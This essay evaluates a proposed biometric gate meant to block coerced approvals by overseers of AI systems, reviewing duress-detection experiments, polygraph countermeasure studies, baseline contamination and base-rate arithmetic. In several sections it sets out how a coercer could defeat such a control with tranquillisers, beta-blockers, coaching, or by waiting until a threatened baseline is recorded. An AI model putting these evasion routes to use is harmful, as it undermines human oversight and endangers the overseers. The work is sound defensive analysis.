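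Error rates were lower with the accusation than with the horror film, and Gupta and Gao think some of the film's scenes were too mild. With the accusation, at one favourable setting, the lock would have opened for 3.2 per cent of stressed readings and refused 2.2 per cent of calm ones (a sensitivity of 96.8 per cent and a specificity of 97.8 per cent). When they added the spoken password, the system refused up to 4.5 per cent of genuine calm attempts. It wrongly accepted stressed users or impostors at rates mostly between 6 and 15 per cent, rising to 22 per cent at some settings.

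The low error rate for calm readings comes from little data. In the typing experiment, each student supplied 18 calm samples of about ten seconds, or roughly three minutes in all. The system trained on half of them and was tested on the rest. No student returned on another day, so the 2.2 per cent error rate doesn't measure how often the lock would refuse the same person a week later. Gupta and Gao expect more false refusals when users are happy, sad or angry.

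They also had to exclude four students who pulled off the sensors when nervous, which left 39. These four may have been among the most frightened in the study. At a gate, a missing reading would presumably block the approval, so excluding them may have made the system look worse at catching fear than it was. Their behavior also shows that some people will take off a sensor when frightened, which a coercer would notice.

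The lock deters a coercer only if he knows that a frightened person can't open it. Gupta and Gao acknowledge that a coercer who doesn't know this could endanger the user, and they leave that problem unsolved. A gate based on an overseer's bodily signals has the same problem.

### The experiment closest to duress

Two years later, in *Coercion Resistance in Authentication Responsibility Shifting*, the same group studied people who guard someone else's secret, such as a colleague who can help reset a password (Gupta, Ding and Gao, 2012). Their position is closer to an overseer's, since the money or network she protects usually belongs to her employer. The study examined whether people become nervous when the loss would fall on somebody else.

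A researcher playing "Alice" gave each volunteer the password to her laptop. Sensors recorded the volunteer's normal skin conductance during a calming video. An actor playing a rude classmate then sent Alice away and copied passwords from the laptop until she returned. Later he came back, sent her out again and demanded the password. He threatened to complain to his professor, who would take strict action against the volunteer.

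Of the 29 students whose data the team used, 86 per cent said they had felt nervous and stressed, and the rest said they had felt neutral. At one setting, the system classified 3.1 per cent of the readings from the confrontation as calm and 1.7 per cent of the calm readings as nervous.

Only four of the 29 gave up the password. The other 25 did not give in, so they were under pressure but not under duress. Even the four may not all have been under duress. One explanation was "I was intimidated and gave in the password", which fits the definition. Others were that the data wasn't the volunteer's own and that Alice could change her password later, which suggests that some gave in partly because they didn't mind giving up the password. The system classed all four as nervous, but a detector that caught only half of such people would still catch all four about one time in 16.

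The self-reports raise another doubt. If every volunteer contributed the same number of readings, about 14 per cent of the readings from the confrontation came from people who said they felt neutral. The system classified only 3.1 per cent of all these readings as calm, so it must have flagged at least three-quarters of those from the neutral group. Perhaps these students were more nervous than they admitted. Or the system may have been responding to the talking, moving and paying attention involved in arguing with a stranger, none of which the calming video required.

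The study shows only that skin conductance distinguishes a quarrel from a landscape video. It had no second group of volunteers who were asked for the password by a polite classmate, without any threat. If the system had passed that group's readings as calm, the result would have been much better evidence that it can detect coercion.

### A coercion test without coercion

Wolotsky, Husain and Choe (2016) describe another lock, meant to defeat coercion attacks, in *Chill-Pass*. The user listens to a minute of music that gives her chills, and the system compares her heart rate and brain waves with an earlier recording. In theory, stress would distort this response and the lock would stay shut.

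Five students took part, and the team paired their recordings in every possible way to get 100 comparisons. The system accepted all five attempts by the right person with the right music and wrongly accepted 7 of 80 attempts by other people, for an accuracy of 92 per cent. These results only measure how well the system recognised people. Wolotsky and colleagues did not simulate coercion by frightening or stressing anyone, which they thought unethical and largely unnecessary because earlier research had linked stress to changes in the brain and heart.

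One of their results makes that reasoning look risky. When the right person listened to music other than her own, the system still accepted 10 of 15 attempts. Wolotsky and colleagues exclude these attempts from the accuracy figure because a real user would always hear her own music. But a system that so often accepts the right person in a different state of mind might also accept her when she is afraid.

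### A perfect score on spliced recordings

The highest score for detecting coercion comes from Almehmadi (2025), in *Cyber Coercion Detection Using LLM-Assisted Multimodal Biometric System*. His system watches how someone types and moves the mouse, and measures heart rate through a camera. One program, trained only on normal behaviour, produces an anomaly score A between 0 and 1. A large language model reads the person's commands and emails along with company policy, and gives a coercion score L between 0 and 100. The system combines them as

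F = w_A · A + w_L · (L / 100)

and raises an alert when F passes a threshold. The weights w_A and w_L slightly favour the language model.

Almehmadi recorded one sequence of office tasks (updating a user's details, deleting user accounts and deleting a database) instead of testing a group of volunteers. He made 20 "normal" versions of the recording by adding small random changes to the typing and mouse movements. He then made "coerced" versions by replacing parts of the normal ones with stressed typing and mouse movements from SWELL-KW and heart signals from the stress condition of WESAD. He ran each combination with and without an email threatening harm unless the person deleted the database.

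The accuracy index was 0.94 with stressed typing alone, 0.93 with mouse movements, 0.96 with heart rate and 1.00 with all three. The design made a perfect score almost inevitable, because the "normal" versions all came from one recording, while the "coerced" versions contained pieces of other people's recordings from other laboratories.

A hypothetical example shows how easy this makes the task. Suppose the original typist leaves 200 ms between keystrokes. Almehmadi varied each interval by a standard deviation of about 8 per cent, which here is 16 ms. Over 100 keystrokes, the average would then vary by only 16/√100 = 1.6 ms between the normal versions. A calm stranger who leaves 220 ms between keystrokes would be 12.5 standard deviations from the original typist's average, so the anomaly program would flag him just for typing at his usual speed.

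Almehmadi could test whether this happened by splicing in calm typing and calm heart signals from the same two datasets. If the system flagged those too, it would be detecting the splice rather than the stress. None of his eight test scenarios includes this control. The paper's error bars don't help either, because they come from resampling just three tasks per scenario.

Even if the system did detect stress, its data came from people who were stressed for reasons other than coercion. The stressed typing came from office workers with too many emails or too little time, and the heart signals came from people doing arithmetic and giving speeches. Almehmadi tried to avoid confusing stress with coercion by requiring some suspicious context as well as a stress signal. Yet with all three stress signals present, the system reported coercion with 100 per cent confidence when the person was only updating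 a user's details and nobody had sent a threat, so it might also report coercion when an employee is just in a hurry.

Almehmadi says most of this himself. He writes that the results "should not be interpreted as evidence" that the system can tell coercion from general work stress, and he describes the reported performance as an upper bound. That's a fair reading, because the study tested whether the parts of the system work together. The index of 1.00 should not influence a decision about a real gate.

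When Almehmadi added the threatening email but no stress signals, the language model still reported coercion with 100 per cent confidence for the database deletion. This scenario represents an overseer who has accepted a threat and is calm, and the model detected the coercion because its input included the threat. The email was unrealistically explicit, and a careful coercer would not send one to a work account. The model also flagged coercion, with 72 per cent confidence on average, when someone deleted the database with no threat and no added stress, so context can cause false alarms about grave actions, just as a racing heart can.

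### Why there are no true cases to test on

Matthew and Anderson complained in 2016 that the lack of data on coercion made it hard to judge how well any detector performs. Ethics rules limit even mild substitutes for coercion. Gupta and colleagues considered recruiting pairs of friends and pressing one to betray the other, but settled for the rude classmate because the betrayal could damage the friendship and their ethics board would not have approved it.

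Consent rules create a further difficulty because volunteers must be free to stop at any time without penalty, while someone under duress faces a penalty for refusing. A volunteer who fully believes she can walk out therefore does not face a credible threat. The students who pulled off Gupta and Gao's sensors used their freedom to stop.

Researchers might still be able to test small real threats. They could pay volunteers 20 dollars and tell them to approve only safe requests, then have an actor threaten to take back half the money unless they approve an unsafe one. Volunteers who believed him and gave in for that reason would be under duress, though with only ten dollars at stake. Comparing them with volunteers who worked under time pressure but without a threat could show whether any signal distinguishes duress from effort. The experiment could not show how people's bodies react to much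 more serious threats, such as a threat to their children.

Military survival schools produce much stronger fear by putting trainees through mock captivity and interrogation. A researcher could have trainees handle approval requests during the interrogation and again during an equally exhausting exercise without demands. This would show how large the bodily response gets, how many people freeze, and whether the sensors keep working. But trainees know the exercise will end, they are often hungry and short of sleep, and armed forces select them partly for toughness, so an office worker might react quite differently.

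Robbery drills are closer to the coerced act, because a bank employee opens a safe on the orders of someone pretending to be armed. Researchers could compare the employee's physiological signals during the drill with those recorded when the employee opens the same safe on an ordinary morning. If the bank announces the drill, staff may feel little fear. If it doesn't, the drill could traumatise them, and somebody might try to fight back.

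Recordings from people on duty, like those of the Albuquerque officers, could include real danger without researchers creating it. If enough bank staff or guards wore sensors for years, some would eventually be recorded during a robbery. Such recordings would be rare, and the victims would probably have been threatened on the spot, so the recordings would be weak evidence about overseers who had lived with a threat for weeks.

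As a more modest next step, Almehmadi plans to record at least 150 people from several organisations, both under everyday work stress and in scripted role-play of coercion, and to label the two separately. Acted coercion is weak evidence about real coercion, but if software couldn't tell an acted threat from a tight deadline, developers would have good reason to doubt that it could recognise a real threat.

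False alarms are much easier to study, because nobody has to be threatened. A company could run a gate silently for several months, let every approval through, and count how many it would have refused, almost all of which would be false alarms. If the gate would have refused none of 3,000 independent approvals by uncoerced people, the company could be about 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate was below 1 in 1,000. LICET's developer could run this test now with volunteers doing ordinary work.

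## Drugs, training and other countermeasures

Unlike the volunteers in a trial like that, a coercer would have a reason to interfere with the readings. A countermeasure is anything people do to change a test's result, such as taking a drug or practising a response. Polygraph researchers have tested both, and their results give some idea of how well a gate would resist them. But a gate measures something slightly different from a polygraph, and under duress the coercer may want a calm reading when the overseer wearing the sensor does not.

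### Drugs and the polygraph

*Meprobamate Reduces Accuracy of Physiological Detection of Deception* (Waid, Orne and colleagues, 1981) tested whether a tranquilliser affects the results of a concealed information test. In the study, 33 male students memorised six words and then tried to hide them during the test. Eleven took meprobamate, 11 took a placebo and 11 took nothing. Another 11 students learned no words and served as the innocent group. Neither the students nor the examiner knew which pills were real. Skin conductance identified 17 of the 22 guilty students who had not taken the drug, but only 3 of the 11 who had.

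Students who had taken the tranquilliser meprobamate still showed skin responses to as many of the critical words as the other students did, but these responses were no stronger than their responses to ordinary words. The examiner could not tell who had taken the drug.

Iacono, Boisvenu and Fleming tried to reproduce the effect with different drugs in *Effects of Diazepam and Methylphenidate on the Electrodermal Detection of Guilty Knowledge* (1984). Forty-five male students in the guilty group watched a burglary filmed from the burglar's point of view, and 15 in the innocent group watched a film of another apartment. The guilty group took diazepam (a tranquilliser sold as Valium), methylphenidate (a stimulant sold as Ritalin) or a placebo. Neither drug helped them avoid detection. In *Use of Antianxiety Drugs as Countermeasures in the Detection of Guilty Knowledge* (1992), Iacono, Cerri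 and colleagues tested 75 students on diazepam, propranolol (a beta-blocker) or meprobamate itself, and again found no effect on the outcome.

A fourth experiment did find an effect. Elaad, Bonwitt and colleagues gave a beta-blocker or a placebo to 20 staff members in a hospital's heart department, then tested whether a polygraph could pick out details such as their names and birthdays. The American Polygraph Association (1982) published the results as a pilot study.

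| Study | Drug | Without the drug | With the drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waid and colleagues | Meprobamate | 17 of 22 detected | 3 of 11 detected |
| Iacono and colleagues (1984) | Diazepam | 11 of 15 detected | 13 of 15 detected |
| Iacono and colleagues (1984) | Methylphenidate | 11 of 15 detected | 13 of 15 detected |
| Iacono and colleagues (1992) | Diazepam, meprobamate, propranolol | No influence on outcome | No influence on outcome |
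| Elaad and colleagues | A beta-blocker | Accuracy index 0.90 | Accuracy index 0.79 |

These groups are too small to support firm conclusions. Three detections out of 11 are compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from 6 to 61 per cent, and 13 out of 15 with a rate from 60 to 98 per cent. So the 1984 result can't rule out that diazepam lets a third of guilty people escape detection. Elaad and colleagues call their difference significant at the 1 per cent level, but the confidence intervals they published overlap, and imply that chance alone would produce a gap that large 2 or 3 per cent of the time.

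The 1992 experiment is strong evidence against the 1981 result, because it used the same tranquilliser and, according to the National Research Council, the same dose. But the mock crimes differed. Iacono and colleagues suggested in 1984 that tranquillisers might work only when little is at stake and anxiety is low. If they are right, drugs would be less useful to a coercer, whose victim has a great deal at stake. But their subjects watched a film of a burglary, which isn't very frightening either, so their results are weak support for the idea.

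Most research on alcohol has studied people who were drunk during the crime, but a gate's designer would want to know what happens when people are drunk during the test. O'Toole and colleagues (1994), in *Alcohol and the physiological detection of deception*, got 32 of 64 "guilty" men drunk for a mock crime and found no significant effect on the later test.

The National Research Council committee thought in 2003 that the published evidence leaned towards drugs having little or no effect on the concealed information test, but that concluding drugs don't matter "would be premature". The few studies covered few drugs, none compared doses, and participants faced no consequences if they were caught. Experimenters had also rarely predicted which signals a drug should change, so even a clear result was hard to interpret.

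The null results are less reassuring for a gate than for a polygraph. A drug that lowers every response equally doesn't affect a polygraph examiner's comparison between responses, but it does affect a gate's comparison with other days. In the 1984 experiment, average skin conductance was 6.5 units on diazepam and 8.7 on placebo, and average heart rate was 77 beats a minute on methylphenidate and 69 on placebo. With 15 people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant. If the differences are real, drugs like these could hide an overseer's alarm from a gate, or make a calm overseer look abnormal, without reducing polygraph accuracy.

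### Training

Most of the evidence that training works comes from Charles Honts, who also defends the polygraph's accuracy. He and his colleagues coached "guilty" volunteers in mock-crime experiments, as a hostile intelligence service might coach its officers. *Effects of Spontaneous Countermeasures Used Against the Comparison Question Test* (Honts, Amato and Gordon, 2001) reports that about half of the people who received expert training in earlier experiments beat the test.

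One of those experiments, *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of Polygraph Tests* (Honts, Raskin and Kircher, 1994), used 120 people from the general community, 80 of them trained. Another, *Mental and Physical Countermeasures Reduce the Accuracy of the Concealed Knowledge Test* (Honts, Devitt and colleagues, 1996), found with 40 people that training also made the concealed information test less accurate. Physical methods worked better than mental ones. Honts has long argued for the polygraph, so he had no obvious motive to exaggerate its weakness.

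Coaching seems to matter. In a 1986 experiment, Rovner gave people similar information about the test and possible countermeasures, but no expert training, and found no effect. In the 2001 study, 192 volunteers took a comparison question test about a stolen dollar. Afterwards, 90 per cent of the guilty ones said they had improvised some way to influence it, but they scored no better than the guilty people who had tried nothing.

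Nearly half of the innocent volunteers also tried to influence the test, and they looked guiltier than those who did not. Their scores averaged −3.9, compared with +4.6 for the others, with negative scores indicating deception. Honts and colleagues conclude that such efforts are likely to backfire. That is plausible, but the volunteers chose for themselves whether to try, so perhaps those who felt themselves reacting badly were more likely to do so.

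Examiners were poor at noticing countermeasures. Three instructors from the US Defense Department's polygraph school rated each chart from the 2001 study for signs of them, and their ratings had a correlation of −0.01 with what the volunteers said they had done. The instructors also barely agreed with one another. Between them, they had 390 chances to catch the 130 volunteers who used countermeasures, but they made only 44 accusations, almost half of them against innocent people.

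An early experiment by Honts's group suggested that countermeasures were detectable, but the group's later experiments mostly found that they were not. The National Research Council committee cites some evidence that motion sensors can detect particular physical countermeasures, but no evidence that examiners can detect mental ones.

The committee also listed serious limits of the training studies. The training was brief, every study used a mock crime, most used research staff as examiners, and most of the positive results came from one group of researchers. The committee was most worried about highly motivated people with extensive training, but found no research on them. It warned that countermeasures might work better or worse in real examinations. It concluded that people can consciously alter every signal the polygraph measures.

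The figure of one half can't be applied to a gate, because a guilty polygraph subject has to reverse the difference between two sets of responses, while a coerced overseer would have to look about as calm as usual for a minute. That may be easier, because she doesn't need to know the questions, or harder, because she has to calm a real fear. In 2003 the committee noted a widespread belief that people can't use mental or physical methods to reduce their response to the question that worries them, but it knew of no published experiments testing this.

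### Who wants a calm reading

A guilty polygraph subject wants to pass and decides how hard to try. Under duress, the coercer wants a calm reading, but it has to come from the overseer's body. Whether she helps him depends on what she expects to happen if she refuses.

An overseer coerced by an intruder in the room may want the gate to detect her duress. She then has no reason to calm herself and might try to exaggerate her signs of alarm. Some people could probably do this, since trained volunteers can change their readings on purpose. But used this way, the gate is an unreliable distress button, and the intruder would learn of the refusal as soon as she did.

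If an overseer believes that a refused approval will get his family hurt, he may want to pass the test as much as the coercer wants him to. He may take any drug he is given, practise for as long as he is told to, and say nothing to colleagues. No laboratory volunteer has had a comparable motive, and in the 2001 study the reward for beating the test was one dollar. But his fear of failing may itself make him fail, as perhaps happened to some of the innocent volunteers. We can't predict from the polygraph experiments which effect would be stronger.

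A coercer who believes the gate can detect duress may give up, in which case the gate has protected the overseer. He may instead threaten to harm her if she fails the check, or force her to take a drug that could injure her. Pereira argues that LICET adds to the effort and risk of coercion, making it more likely to be noticed in some other way, for example by a witness or medical staff. But some of that risk would fall on the victim, and an overseer who approves requests alone at home has no witness.

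### A threat that lasts for weeks

A coercer who can wait may need no drugs or training, because responses tend to shrink with repetition. Iacono and colleagues (1984) saw this process, called habituation, within a single ten-question test. By about the sixth question, details of the burglary produced hardly more skin response than irrelevant details did, and the second half of the test did not improve overall accuracy. They also cite three earlier studies in which accuracy fell each time the same person repeated the same test.

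All of this happened in low-stakes laboratory sessions, and Iacono and colleagues expected someone guilty of a real crime to habituate less. Fear for one's children might fade more slowly still. Weeks of dread and bad sleep could even raise an overseer's arousal all day, which would make her easier to detect as long as the gate still had her earlier baseline for comparison.

That depends on the baseline. Suppose a threat raises one of her signals by 2 standard deviations and keeps it there. Measured against an old baseline, her average reading has a z-score of 2. If half of the sessions in a new baseline took place after the threat began, two things change. The mean rises by 1, and the mixture of calm and threatened sessions widens the spread, from a standard deviation of 1 to

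√(1 + 0.5 × 0.5 × 2²) = √2 ≈ 1.41

so the same reading now has a z-score of (2 − 1)/1.41, or about 0.7. If all the sessions came after the threat began, the z-score is zero, and the gate treats her fear as her normal state.

LICET's baselines expire after 30 days, so a coercer would have to wait at most a month for the overseer to record a new one under threat. If fear shifted all five of LICET's signals by 2 standard deviations during that recording, the gate would wrongly refuse more than 99 per cent of her approvals after the threat ended, because her signals would no longer match the baseline.

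There is only the overseer's word that she was calm during her baseline sessions, and a coercer can dictate what she says. LICET's request for manual confirmation of unusual readings would not solve this, because LICET identifies those readings by comparing them with the current baseline, which may already be contaminated.

An operator could keep the old baselines and investigate any new baseline that differs sharply from the last. This would catch some long-lasting threats, but it would also flag people who had taken up running, had a baby or started a new medicine.

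### What LICET says about drugs

Pereira's boldest claim about drugs is that "no currently known pharmacological combination" defeats all five signals and leaves the overseer with enough circulation to think. Pereira cites no source for this claim. Elsewhere in the paragraph, Pereira cites a 1986 handbook chapter for the claim that beta-blockers don't suppress skin conductance, and the 1982 stage-fright study for the claim that heart rate variability still falls under stress in someone who has taken one. Both citations support points about a single class of drug, which is far too little evidence for a claim about every combination.

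Beta-blockers don't block the sweat glands directly, because the nerves that drive the glands use a different chemical messenger from the one these drugs act against. But a drug can also reduce sweating by making a person less alarmed. In the pilot study by Elaad and colleagues, the accuracy index for skin conductance was 0.85 on placebo and 0.73 on the beta-blocker, while breathing was unaffected. This is weak evidence, because the study had ten people per group and the 1992 experiment found no effect of propranolol, but it is enough to question whether skin conductance is immune to beta-blockers.

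The same pilot study strengthens the earlier objection that LICET's beta-blocker rule applies only when the heart has sped up. People on the drug had an average pulse of 64, against 75 on placebo, so a serious threat would have to raise their pulse a long way to trigger the rule. LICET has no rule for tranquillisers, the drugs that polygraph researchers argued about, so the gate would have to rely on its distance score to detect them.

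A proper test would randomly assign medically screened volunteers to a drug or a placebo, and to a stressful task or a quiet one, without telling the people who run the gate who had taken what. It would have to measure four refusal rates:

- The rate for quiet volunteers on placebo is the ordinary false-alarm rate.
- The rate for quiet volunteers on the drug shows what the gate does to honest people who take that medicine.
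- The rate for stressed volunteers on placebo shows whether the gate detects stress at all. If it doesn't, there is nothing for a drug to hide.
- The rate for stressed volunteers on the drug shows how much detection is left.

If the gate refused all of 60 stressed and drugged volunteers, the researchers could be about 95 per cent confident that fewer than 1 in 20 such people would get through. That would be a useful finding about one drug at one dose, provided the gate didn't also refuse nearly everyone who was calm. Some combination of drugs might still work, and an ethics committee would rightly limit how many the researchers could test. Pereira could defend a narrower claim that lists the medicines tested and the refusal rate for each. The draft reports no test of this kind.

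### Prescriptions and illness

Far more overseers will take medicine because a doctor prescribed it than because a coercer supplied it. The drugs in these experiments are ordinary medicines: beta-blockers for high blood pressure and irregular heartbeats, methylphenidate for attention disorders, and diazepam for anxiety.

Polygraph researchers usually exclude people who are in poor health or take certain medicines. Honts and colleagues (2001) turned away anyone on prescription medicine for high blood pressure, a heart condition or a psychological disorder. In 1984, Iacono and colleagues had a physician screen their volunteers, and Elaad and colleagues tested only people in good health. These exclusions protected the volunteers and made the results easier to interpret, but the accuracy figures therefore come from groups healthier than most workforces. The National Research Council committee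 cites interfering medicines as one reason medical tests do worse in general use than in their first trials.

A drug that affects only one signal can cause many more refusals. Suppose a calm overseer starts a prescription that lowers her tremor to 2 standard deviations below her baseline and leaves the other four signals unchanged. Under the assumptions used earlier for LICET's distance limit of 2.5, the gate would refuse 28 per cent of her approvals before the prescription and about 66 per cent after it. The size of the shift is hypothetical, but LICET's own beta-blocker rule checks for this kind of shift.

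The drug rules add to the problem because they make no allowance for prescriptions. A woman who takes a beta-blocker for her blood pressure and has a fever that speeds up her heart could match the pattern for a beta-blocker attack, and the gate would then have to refuse her and report a drug anomaly. A patient on strong painkillers could match the opioid pattern. Refusing him might be sensible, since opioids can cloud judgement, but the reason would have nothing to do with coercion.

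Illness causes similar errors even without medicine. Fever, pain, an overactive thyroid or an abnormal heart rhythm can change one or more of the signals. Stanley Slowik, who ran a polygraph firm, wrote in the American Polygraph Association's journal in 1982 that an examiner who knows a suspect was recently ill may recognise that erratic responses come from the illness and not from an attempt to distort the test. A gate can't allow for illness in this way unless the overseer tells her employer about her health.

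New baseline sessions would solve much of the problem for someone who takes the same medicine every day, although a missed dose might then look like an anomaly. But the operator can't tell from the readings alone whether a lasting change came from a pill, an illness or a threat. If the operator updated baselines more often, newly medicated overseers would spend less time locked out, but a coercer also wouldn't have to wait as long for the system to treat signs of duress as normal.

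## What the error rates mean when duress is rare

Medicines, illness and grave decisions can make an overseer fail the check without being coerced. Uncoerced approvals will also vastly outnumber coerced ones, so even a check with good error rates could raise thousands of false alarms for every true one. The share of alarms that are true, called the positive predictive value (PPV), depends on how common coercion is (the base rate) as well as on the sensors.

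### From error rates to alarms

Suppose overseers give N approvals, and a share p of them are under duress. A gate with sensitivity Se and specificity Sp raises N × p × Se true alarms and N × (1 − p) × (1 − Sp) false ones. Dividing the true alarms by all the alarms cancels N and leaves

PPV = (Se × p) / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

The National Research Council applied the polygraph error rates quoted in the first section to a hypothetical group of 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies. It called the threshold that fails more people "suspicious" and the one that fails fewer "friendly".

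| Threshold | Spies who fail | Loyal employees who fail | Share of failures who are spies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 8 of 10 | 1,598 | 1 in 201 |
| Friendly | 2 of 10 | 39 | about 1 in 20 |

The committee called this an unacceptable choice for screening staff at the US Energy Department's laboratories. It added that screening for anything rarer than about 1 in 1,000 requires far more accuracy than polygraphs have.

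Duress is probably much rarer than that. Suppose a company has 20 overseers who each approve 20 requests a day, 250 days a year, and a coercer forces one of those 100,000 approvals. The gate has a sensitivity of 85 per cent and a specificity of 90 per cent. All these inputs are illustrative. The error rates are generous because, if readings follow normal curves of equal width, they imply an accuracy index of about 0.95, higher than the median for any group of polygraph studies described earlier.

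The gate would raise about 10,000 false alarms a year (99,999 × 0.10) and, on average, 0.85 true ones, so roughly one alarm in 11,800 would be true. Each overseer would get about two false refusals on an ordinary day. At the 28 per cent false-alarm rate calculated earlier for LICET, the company would have about 28,000 false alarms a year.

With a specificity of 99.9 per cent and the same sensitivity, there would be about 100 false alarms, and one alarm in about 119 would be true. The designer would need a better device to reach that specificity without losing sensitivity. Raising the threshold to reach it on the same normal curves would cut the sensitivity from 85 to about 22 per cent, and one alarm in about 455 would be true.

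For half of the alarms to be true, false alarms must be as rare as true ones:

1 − Sp = Se × p / (1 − p) = 0.85 / 99,999

That is a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 118,000. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is that low, the company would need about 353,000 independent honest approvals with no false alarms, which would take three and a half years at its ordinary workload.

### How often coercers force an approval

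Nobody publishes a rate of coerced approvals for AI systems, so the nearest evidence comes from robbery and extortion.

The crime rate per cash machine transaction is roughly comparable to a rate of duress per approval. *Robbery at Automated Teller Machines* (Scott, 2001), a guide for police, puts it between one crime per 1 million transactions and one per 3.5 million. Forced withdrawals must be rarer, because these figures, taken from old bank surveys, cover every kind of crime at the machines, and in most robberies the robber waits until the customer has taken out the cash. But an overseer who can release millions is a more tempting target than a cash machine customer, since the average robbery brought in only 100 to 200 dollars.

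Better figures for forced withdrawals don't seem to exist. Staff preparing the Federal Trade Commission's *Report on Emergency Technology for Use with ATMs* (2010) asked federal agencies, police forces and banks, and found no agency that counted withdrawals under duress. Los Angeles police reports had a box for cash-machine robberies, but it didn't show whether the robber had forced the withdrawal. The FBI's statistics did include robberies in which bank employees were made to take money out of a machine on the premises, and those employees were in a position closer to an overseer's. But the statistics covered only reported crimes, and calculating a rate would also require the number of times staff opened the machines without being threatened.

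Attacks on cryptocurrency owners resemble coerced approvals more closely, because the attacker often makes the victim authorise an irreversible transfer. The security company CertiK (2026) verified 52 such attacks worldwide in the first half of 2026. In one, intruders forced a couple in a house near Paris to transfer about 900,000 euros in bitcoin.

These counts are far from complete. CertiK found 33 attacks in France in those six months, while the French interior minister reported 77. By mid-August the ministry's count of kidnappings, extortions and armed robberies had reached 90, according to Business AM's *Pourquoi la France est soudainement devenue l'un des pays les plus dangereux* (2026). Sources also disagree about 2024. Fortune (2025) gave 24 attacks for that year, from a list kept by the bitcoin developer Jameson Lopp, and warned that the true number was probably much higher. CertiK's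 *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* counted 72 attacks in 2025, a 75 per cent rise by its own calculation, which implies about 41 in 2024.

Surveys can reach victims who never went to the police. *Anatomy of a High-Profile Data Breach* (2023) surveyed people affected by a leak of customer data from a cryptocurrency wallet company, and two respondents reported a physical threat. But a threat doesn't always lead to a forced transfer, and none of these sources counts the transfers that owners made freely.

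A yearly risk per person can at least be turned into a rate per approval. An overseer in the imaginary company gives 5,000 approvals a year. If coercers forced one approval a year from 1 in every 100 such overseers, which would be alarmingly common, the base rate would be 1 in 500,000. The 1 in 100,000 used above assumes that coercers force an approval from 1 overseer in 20 every year. That is surely too high for most workplaces, so it makes the gate look better than it would be in practice. A small group that organised criminals had singled out might face a higher rate.

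### What an alarm adds

A defender of the gate can reply that a true alarm is rare only because duress is rare, and that an alarm is still informative. Dividing the true alarms by the false ones shows by how much:

odds of duress after an alarm = p / (1 − p) × Se / (1 − Sp)

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio, here 0.85 / 0.10 = 8.5. An alarm multiplies the odds of duress by 8.5, whatever they were before. The absence of an alarm multiplies them by (1 − Se) / Sp, which is 0.15 / 0.90, or one-sixth.

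| Chance of duress before the reading | After an alarm | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 11,800 | 1 in 600,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 119 | 1 in 6,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 13 | 1 in 600 |
| 1 in 10 | 49% | 1 in 55 |
| 1 in 2 | 89% | 1 in 7 |

The reply is correct, and it matters when the operator already has a reason to worry. Suppose a security team learns that a stranger has been following an overseer's children, and puts the chance that her next approval is coerced at 1 in 10. An alarm would raise that to about 1 in 2. But a team that worried would presumably check on her with or without an alarm, since the chance would still be 1 in 55 if none sounded. For routine approvals, the chance of coercion is tiny and remains tiny even after an alarm.

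### Paying for a second check

A low predictive value is tolerable if a false alarm causes little trouble. Suppose each alarm triggers a three-minute check that stops 80 per cent of coerced approvals and clears 99 per cent of honest ones, and that the check's errors are independent of the gate's. Checking the 10,000 alarms would take 500 hours a year. Together, the gate and the check would stop an average of 0.68 coerced approvals a year and wrongly refuse about 100 honest ones.

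Spending the same 500 hours on approvals picked at random would stop only 0.08 coerced approvals a year. Checking every approval would stop 0.80 but take 5,000 hours. The gate would therefore stop 8.5 times as many coerced approvals per hour of checking as random selection, which matches the likelihood ratio. If an hour costs 100 dollars, each coerced approval stopped costs about 74,000 dollars, not counting the sensors and delays. A bank might pay that to prevent the theft of 10 million dollars, but not to protect payments of 5,000 dollars.

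This is the best case for a gate based on bodily signals, and it depends on the second check. The National Research Council observed that doctors often use imperfect screening tests because a more accurate test can follow, but no such follow-up exists for the polygraph. Its committee therefore advised that, if an agency uses the polygraph at all, a failed test should lead only to further investigation and never directly to action against the employee.

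The check must also fail for different reasons than the gate does. A second reading ten minutes later would repeat most false alarms, because a fever or the stress of a frightening decision lasts longer than that. Phoning the overseer to ask if she is all right would quickly resolve false alarms, but a coercer could tell her what to answer. Some police forces require a more independent check for burglar alarms, and won't send officers until the alarm company has seen signs of a crime on camera or in person. Video can show, for example, that a pet set off the motion sensor.

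### Keeping the gate for grave decisions

A designer could also use the gate only where coercion is most likely. If all the coercion in the company falls on the 100 most serious of its 100,000 approvals, the base rate among those is 1 in 100. The gate would raise about ten false alarms a year, and one alarm in 13 would be true.

Police give similar advice about alarms that people press when threatened. The Louisville Metro Police Department's *Appropriate Use of Duress Hold up and Panic Alarms* recommends them only for people at greater risk, such as those who handle large sums of money, and calls for special training and frequent drills. The cryptocurrency attacks also suggest that coercion is more common where the rewards are high. Business AM describes leaked tax and customer records that gave criminals the names, addresses and wealth of possible victims.

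However, false alarms are likely to be more common on grave decisions. If their rate on those 100 approvals were 40 per cent instead of 10, only one alarm in 48 would be true. A coercer can also avoid the gate. The Federal Trade Commission expected that robbers might respond to protected cash machines by using unprotected ones, or by waiting until the customer had withdrawn the money. Similarly, a coercer who faced a gate on large payments could demand several smaller ones. Limiting the gate works best when the dangerous actions are few, easy to list and impossible to split up.

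### Several signals with one cause

If one alarm multiplies the odds of duress by 8.5, two independent alarms would multiply them by 8.5², or about 72, and five by about 44,000. Even with independent signals, a gate that refused only when all five alarmed would catch just 44 per cent of coerced approvals, and about 31 per cent of its alarms would be true.

The multiplication is valid only if the signals' false alarms are independent among honest approvals and their detections are independent among coerced ones. Bodily signals are unlikely to meet that condition. An overseer who has just had an argument may have a fast heart rate, damp skin and shaky hands, so the same argument could cause false alarms from all three sensors.

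Suppose two signals each alarm on 10 per cent of honest approvals. If they were independent, both would alarm on 1 per cent. But if the second alarms 60 per cent of the time when the first does, both alarm on 6 per cent. If both alarm on 80 per cent of coerced approvals, the likelihood ratio for a double alarm is 0.80 / 0.06, or about 13. Adding the second signal therefore raises the ratio from 8.5 to about 13, rather than to the 72 that independent signals would give.

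Adding more sensors of the same kind eventually stops helping, because at best they can establish whether the overseer is afraid. In the invented figures from the section on laboratory studies, 70 per cent of coerced overseers and 3 per cent of the others are afraid when they approve. A perfect fear detector would therefore have a likelihood ratio of 0.70 / 0.03, or about 23. In the company's 100,000 approvals, about one alarm in 4,300 would be true, and adding sensors that respond only to fear could not improve that rate.

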